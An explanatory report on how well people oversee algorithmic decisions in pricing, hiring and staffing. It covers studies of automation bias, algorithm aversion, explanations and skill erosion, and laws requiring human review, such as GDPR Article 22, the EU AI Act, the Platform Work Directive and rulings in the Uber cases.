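Recruiters with the 85% software spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% software, so better software led to less careful work by that measure. But both groups opened about the same number of sections in each application. The evidence that the first group's decisions were worse is much weaker. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. The group with the weaker software did better on a score that also counted recruiters' confidence, but only at the edge of statistical significance. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* overstates the results by calling them "clear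 and striking".

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions also described the two programs differently, with phrases such as "a few mistakes" and "some mistakes", so the wording itself may have affected the results. Collins also points out that recruiters using the 85% software would have scored more than ten points higher if they had accepted everything it suggested.

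By a rough estimate from the published averages, recruiters with the weaker software overrode about 47 recommendations per 100 applications, correcting 24 mistakes and introducing 23. Those with the better software overrode about 26, correcting 8 and introducing 18. The share of overrides that helped, h in the formula for the winter coats, was about a half with the weaker software and under a third with the better software. Part of that fall occurs because better software leaves fewer mistakes to correct. The estimates also imply that recruiters caught nearly all of the weaker software's mistakes, which is hard to believe because they got 28% of decisions wrong on their own.

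### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

Many firms hope to keep people alert by having the software explain each result. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments from 27 articles. People who got advice with explanations performed tasks better than people who got no advice, but only slightly better than people who got advice without explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

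Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, studied what people did when an AI model gave them wrong advice. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars, none of them dealers, whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. The model based its advice on photographs and technical details, and the researchers chose the cars so that this advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw a written explanation, and some saw the model's separate assessments based on the photographs and on the technical details.

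| What participants saw | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| No separate verdicts | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations led people to accept more of the right advice but didn't help them reject the wrong advice, and the separate verdicts made them worse at rejecting it. People took agreement between the two verdicts as a sign that the advice was right, although the advice was no more reliable when the verdicts agreed than when they disagreed. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a paper on tutoring, cites more hopeful earlier work in which people questioned an AI's decision more when its visual and written explanations conflicted.

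Participants in the car experiment overrode about 30% of the advice, and roughly two-thirds of those overrides were mistakes. Even the best group was right only 66.9% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if it had accepted all the advice.

Explanations may work better when people find out whether they were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people using AI with the better of the two working alone. When people got explanations but no feedback on outcomes, the combination did worse by about 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both, it did better by about 0.3, although the uncertainty range includes no gain. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

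Managers often don't get this kind of feedback, because firms rarely learn what would have happened if they had set another price or hired an applicant they rejected. Even when a manager hires someone, she may wait months to find out whether she chose well.

### Trusting software too much and too little

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject software that is better than their own judgement. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people became less willing to use an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

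Aversion is probably most common when people have seen the software fail and must choose between it and their own judgement. Automation bias is more likely when the software is usually right, checking takes time, and nothing on the screen looks wrong. Experience seems to make people more independent of the software, which can help or hurt. Dell'Acqua found that experienced recruiters gained more than inexperienced ones from the weakest software but less from the almost perfect software.

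The same people can reject good advice and accept bad advice. In the used-car experiment, participants rejected more than a quarter of the right advice and accepted about 60% of the wrong advice. Recruiters using almost perfect software still rejected 15% of its recommendations, and nearly all of those rejections were mistakes.

A firm that only encourages its managers to trust the software may therefore lead them to reject fewer good recommendations but accept more bad ones. Adherence rises in both cases, as it did among Zara's franchise managers after the change to their screens, so a firm also has to check whether the newly accepted recommendations are good.

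### One model across several managers' jobs

Even a manager who understands the software well may be responsible for only part of what it decides. *The Algorithm and the Org Chart* is an ethnography of a large online clothing retailer, which the researchers call AlgoCo. One of them worked there for ten months as an unpaid programme manager.

About 200 people planned and bought AlgoCo's clothes. Managers divided the work into pieces that one person could handle, so a buyer might choose 20,000 items of men's denim and have her own targets for revenue and profit margin. Data scientists then built software that recommended a plan for each buyer within seconds, using calculations that had taken weeks in spreadsheets.

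The data scientists and buyers noticed that the software predicted better results when it planned for a whole team at once. It could then include clothes that fell between two buyers' areas, such as androgynous styles, and move purchases from one kind of clothing to another. These gains were the software's predictions, not measured sales.

Suppose a team-wide plan moves 3,000 items from denim to knitwear. The denim buyer can judge whether the missing jeans would have sold, and the knitwear buyer can judge the extra jumpers. If the denim buyer puts her jeans back, she also changes her colleague's plan. Their manager sees both totals but, according to one data scientist, managers at that level don't buy anything. Each of the three can check part of the plan, but perhaps none can tell whether the move was a good idea. The researchers don't draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow from how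 AlgoCo divided the work.

AlgoCo considered having a whole team review several plans together, without separate purchasing targets for each buyer. The manager of the plus-size team agreed to try it. When the researcher returned a year later, the company still hadn't settled on a new structure.

The data scientists encouraged the buyers to add a rule to the software and watch the predicted results change. A buyer who wanted 10% of her styles to be red could see how much worse the predicted results would be. This taught her what the software was optimizing for and how much her preference mattered. But if the software underestimated demand for red clothes, it would also overstate the harm from her rule, and this exercise wouldn't reveal the mistake.

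### Losing the skill to step in

The new software took over many of these calculations from AlgoCo's planners, who had done them by hand. Lisanne Bainbridge warned about such changes in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave a person to watch the system and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't practise, and they are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. The system also tends to fail in unusual conditions, when taking over requires more skill than the routine work did.

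Bainbridge also saw that the first supervisors of an automated system can rely on what they learned by doing the job themselves, but their successors won't have that experience. A manager who priced coats by hand for ten years may be good at noticing an unreasonable discount, but someone who started after the firm automated pricing may never have set a price.

The clearest recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine, not management. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The AI may not have caused the whole fall, because the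 patients may have differed between the two periods and the study did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI.

Software development offers some evidence for Bainbridge's point about successors. In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 mostly junior developers learned an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those who worked without one averaged 67%. The study measured learning in a single session, so it doesn't show whether people lose skills they already have.

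*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm whose accountants had relied on software to handle a company's long-term assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm stopped using the software, the accountants struggled to do the work themselves. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss of skill while the software was running. This is one case, and the people who lost the skill were doing the accounting rather than supervising it.

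It is still uncertain whether pricing or staffing managers lose their judgement in the same way. Some of the skill may not be worth keeping, since few firms need a planner who can do weeks of spreadsheet calculations by hand. But a warehouse manager who can shut off the staffing software does need to stay in practice.

A firm could check whether a manager's judgement is getting worse by having her set a small random sample of prices every week before she sees the software's recommendations. For a manager with 3,000 prices, a sample of 50 would be less than 2%. If the firm used her prices for half of the sample and the software's for the rest, it could compare the two, and she would stay in practice.

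## Laws that require a person in the decision

Several laws now require firms to involve a person when software makes decisions about workers or job applicants, or to offer a human review. In the used-car experiment, people who were free to disagree still accepted about 60% of the wrong advice, so a rule that only requires a person to be involved may achieve little. The stronger laws also specify what that person must know and be able to do.

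Most of these laws cover decisions about people, so they don't require anyone to approve the price of a coat or an order for car parts. Trading has its own controls. RealPage's settlement limits pressure on users not to override its software, but only when that pressure comes from RealPage.

| Rule | What it covers | What it requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with serious effects | A legal ground and, in most cases, human review on request | May 2018 |
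| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk AI, including many employment systems | Trained overseers who can override the system | 2 December 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital platforms | A person must decide on suspensions and dismissals | National laws due 2 December 2026 |
| California privacy rules | Major decisions without real human involvement | Notice and, with exceptions, a right to opt out | 1 January 2027 |
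| New York City Local Law 144 | Some hiring and promotion software | A yearly bias audit, but no human review | Enforced since July 2023 |

### Scores that others rely on

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. A firm can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rewording that would let firms use the contract exception even when a person could have made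 the decision.

Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, decisions still count as "solely" automated, and the article still applies, if an employee merely clicks "accept" on every one. The reviewer should consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also saw that applicants could otherwise get no explanation, since SCHUFA would deny having decided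 and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The same reasoning should apply to hiring. If a manager reads only 50 of 1,000 applications, the rejections of the other 950 are probably solely automated, even if she reads the 50 carefully. If an outside vendor calculated the scores, the vendor might also have made an Article 22 decision. This would weaken, in Europe, the argument Workday is making in America that only its customers decide.

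How strongly an employer has to rely on a score before these laws apply is less clear. Staff may agree with the software most of the time, but that doesn't settle the question, so a court has to look at what they did.

### What Uber's reviewers did

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked at this in April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud after its software flagged them. Uber said the software didn't make the final decision, because a specialist team in Kraków investigated and two of its members had to agree before closing an account. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown the team's involvement to be much more than symbolic. It relied on facts such as these:

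- Uber hadn't explained what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had.
- The drivers hadn't had a personal conversation with a reviewer before losing their accounts.
- Uber's messages to the drivers used standard wording and gave only general accusations.

Requiring two people to agree adds almost nothing if both see the same fraud flag and little else, even though the rule looks stricter than most firms' procedures. It can also make the review worse by leaving each reviewer less time per case. If ten reviewers each work 35 hours a week and together handle 2,000 flagged accounts in that time, a single reviewer can spend 10.5 minutes on each account. With two reviewers per account, each has just over five minutes, unless the company hires more people.

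In Ola's case, the court ruled that the company had to explain how it profiled drivers, including how its fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles worked. Drivers may still have to press for an explanation after they win. In October 2023, a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 because it hadn't properly explained its decisions about two drivers.

### Overseers under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design each one so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires employers that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system on them.

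The EU AI Act counts AI as high-risk if it screens applicants, evaluates workers, influences promotion or dismissal, or assigns tasks based on someone's behaviour or traits. A simple yes-or-no question about driving licences probably isn't AI under the Act's definition, although it can get an applicant rejected just as quickly.

Hard enforcement looks difficult to combine with Article 14. If Amazon used software in Europe that assigned warehouse workers according to their individual speed, someone would have to be able to override it, but that person need not be the manager on the warehouse floor. A firm could perhaps comply by letting a trained specialist at head office override the software, much as Amazon's pilot left that power to a product manager. The manager who can see the delayed truck would still be unable to change the assignments.

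Employers were supposed to start following these rules on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law that took effect on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date for employment systems is 2 December 2027, so nobody can yet say whether the duties work.

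### Platform workers and everyone else

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The Platform Work Directive gives them stronger rights to human review than the AI Act does. Under the directive, only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for a review of these and other important decisions, and the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks.

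The directive also requires that reviewers have the authority to override automated decisions, and it bars the platform from dismissing, disciplining or otherwise penalising them for doing this job. An Uber reviewer whose boss thought she reinstated too many drivers would have some legal protection, though she might struggle to prove that this was why she didn't get a promotion.

Most of these rights don't yet exist in practice. Only four of the 27 member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline to implement the directive (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed their laws by 1 December, and the fourth appears to be Lithuania, judging by a Hungarian report (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). In the other countries, a courier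 generally can't rely on the directive against a private company until the national parliament passes its law.

A warehouse worker or shop assistant with an ordinary employment contract doesn't get these rights. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked for a law to change that. Its resolution, available on EUR-Lex, recommends that a person always make decisions on hiring, dismissal, pay changes and discipline. Workers with good reason to think a system was faulty would also be able to demand a review of the whole system, not just a single warning.

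The European Commission plans to cover algorithmic management in a broader Quality Jobs Act, and consulted unions and employers on it until 28 September (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). Unions want rules based on keeping humans in control, while the employers' group BusinessEurope warns that too much regulation could harm competitiveness (Pape, *Towards a quality jobs act*, 2026). At the end of November, the Commission still hoped to adopt its proposal in early December (Aloisi and De Stefano, *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, 2026). Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it, so it won't bind employers soon.

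### California and other states

California has the most detailed American definition of human review. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the state's privacy law will have to notify people before using software to replace human decisions about hiring, pay, work assignments or dismissal. They will also have to let people opt out unless an exception applies, such as when the business offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

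These rules don't apply if a person is properly involved. That person must know how to interpret the software's output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager with six seconds per case would have trouble doing that review. But the employer is the first to judge whether she meets that requirement, and has an incentive to decide that she does.

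A separate set of California rules, in force since October 2025, applies the state's discrimination law to automated employment decisions and makes employers keep the related records for four years, but doesn't require a person to decide. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 doesn't require that either. It bans AI that has a discriminatory effect on workers or applicants and requires employers to disclose their use of AI to both groups. California's governor vetoed a bill in October 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. A 2024 Colorado law provided for an appeal with human review where technically feasible, but legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect.

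### When employers decide whether the law applies

Under New York City's hiring law, a firm's duties depend on its own account of how it uses software. Employers must have an independent auditor test covered tools for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human discretion or "substantially" assists it. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

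Suppose two employers buy the same software and each interviews only the top 50 of 1,000 applicants. One says it relies on the score, so it needs an audit. The other needs no audit because it says its recruiters give equal weight to the score, experience and education, but an outsider can't tell whether they do.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found published audits from 18, or under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others broke the law, because an employer with no published audit might not use automated hiring software, might have decided that the law didn't cover its software, or might be ignoring its duties.

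The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% didn't reach the right place. Enforcement that depends on complaints was likely to be weak because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved.

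Article 22 and the California rules create a similar incentive, because a firm has fewer duties if it can say that a person made the decision. The AI Act is harder to avoid this way. It exempts systems that don't materially influence decisions, but the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, as most software that scores applicants does.

### Green's case against oversight duties

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, argues that requirements for human oversight can do harm even when organisations follow them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they mostly assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, though the evidence suggests they do this badly. People struggle to judge how reliable an algorithm is, and they often override it when it is right and follow it when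 it is wrong.

A government might hesitate to buy an unreliable algorithm that affects people's freedom or benefits, but it may go ahead if the law allows the purchase as long as an official has the final say. The official's presence makes the system look safe without correcting its errors. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the official instead of on the leaders who bought the system or the company that built it.

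Before an organisation uses a system, Green would require it to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The argument applies fairly well to firms. Citigroup's trader had the formal power to stop the mistaken order, so it was easy to blame the trader instead of the badly designed warnings. But firms don't need public approval to buy software. The nearest equivalent is probably negotiating with workers before introducing the software, which Aloisi and De Stefano favour. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and kept the productivity gains.

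Green's evidence supports testing human review before relying on it, and some forms of it would pass the test. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Software gave each report a risk score, and staff decided whether to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and nobody had told the staff which ones. Staff were still less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

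### What reviewers need

The hotline staff had information of their own, since they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. Uber never showed that its reviewers had anything comparable. A reviewer who sees only the software's score and explanation has little to check them against.

Review time is easier to measure. A firm can divide its reviewers' hours by the number of cases, as in the Uber example, and see whether they had time to read each file. A reviewer with five seconds per case can't make a good decision, though more time doesn't guarantee a better one.

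The person needs authority over the decision in question, including the authority to make changes beyond the software's limits. Being able to make such changes may explain some of Zalando's better overrides. Requiring a supervisor's approval doesn't necessarily defeat the purpose, as the hotline shows, provided the supervisor sometimes approves.

The hardest condition to meet may be that reviewers face no penalty for disagreeing with the system, because even a small penalty can deter them. Having to justify an override was enough to deter Amazon's retail staff. If a reviewer reinstates a driver who then commits fraud, her boss will probably hear about it, but an innocent driver she leaves suspended may just give up. So she could believe that 40% of the flags are wrong and still find it safer to uphold them all.

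Written reasons are still useful to the worker and to a court that wants to know whether anyone really decided. But if a firm requires them only when the reviewer disagrees with the system, agreeing is quicker. The firm could remove this incentive by requiring two sentences of explanation for every suspension, whether the reviewer upholds or reverses it. This would take more staff time, so a firm might reserve it for decisions as serious as dismissal.

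Regulators could test a platform's human review by adding 50 suspensions known to be wrong to its ordinary queue, without telling the reviewers, and counting how many the reviewers reverse. If they uphold 45, the platform isn't providing much of a review, regardless of its written procedure.
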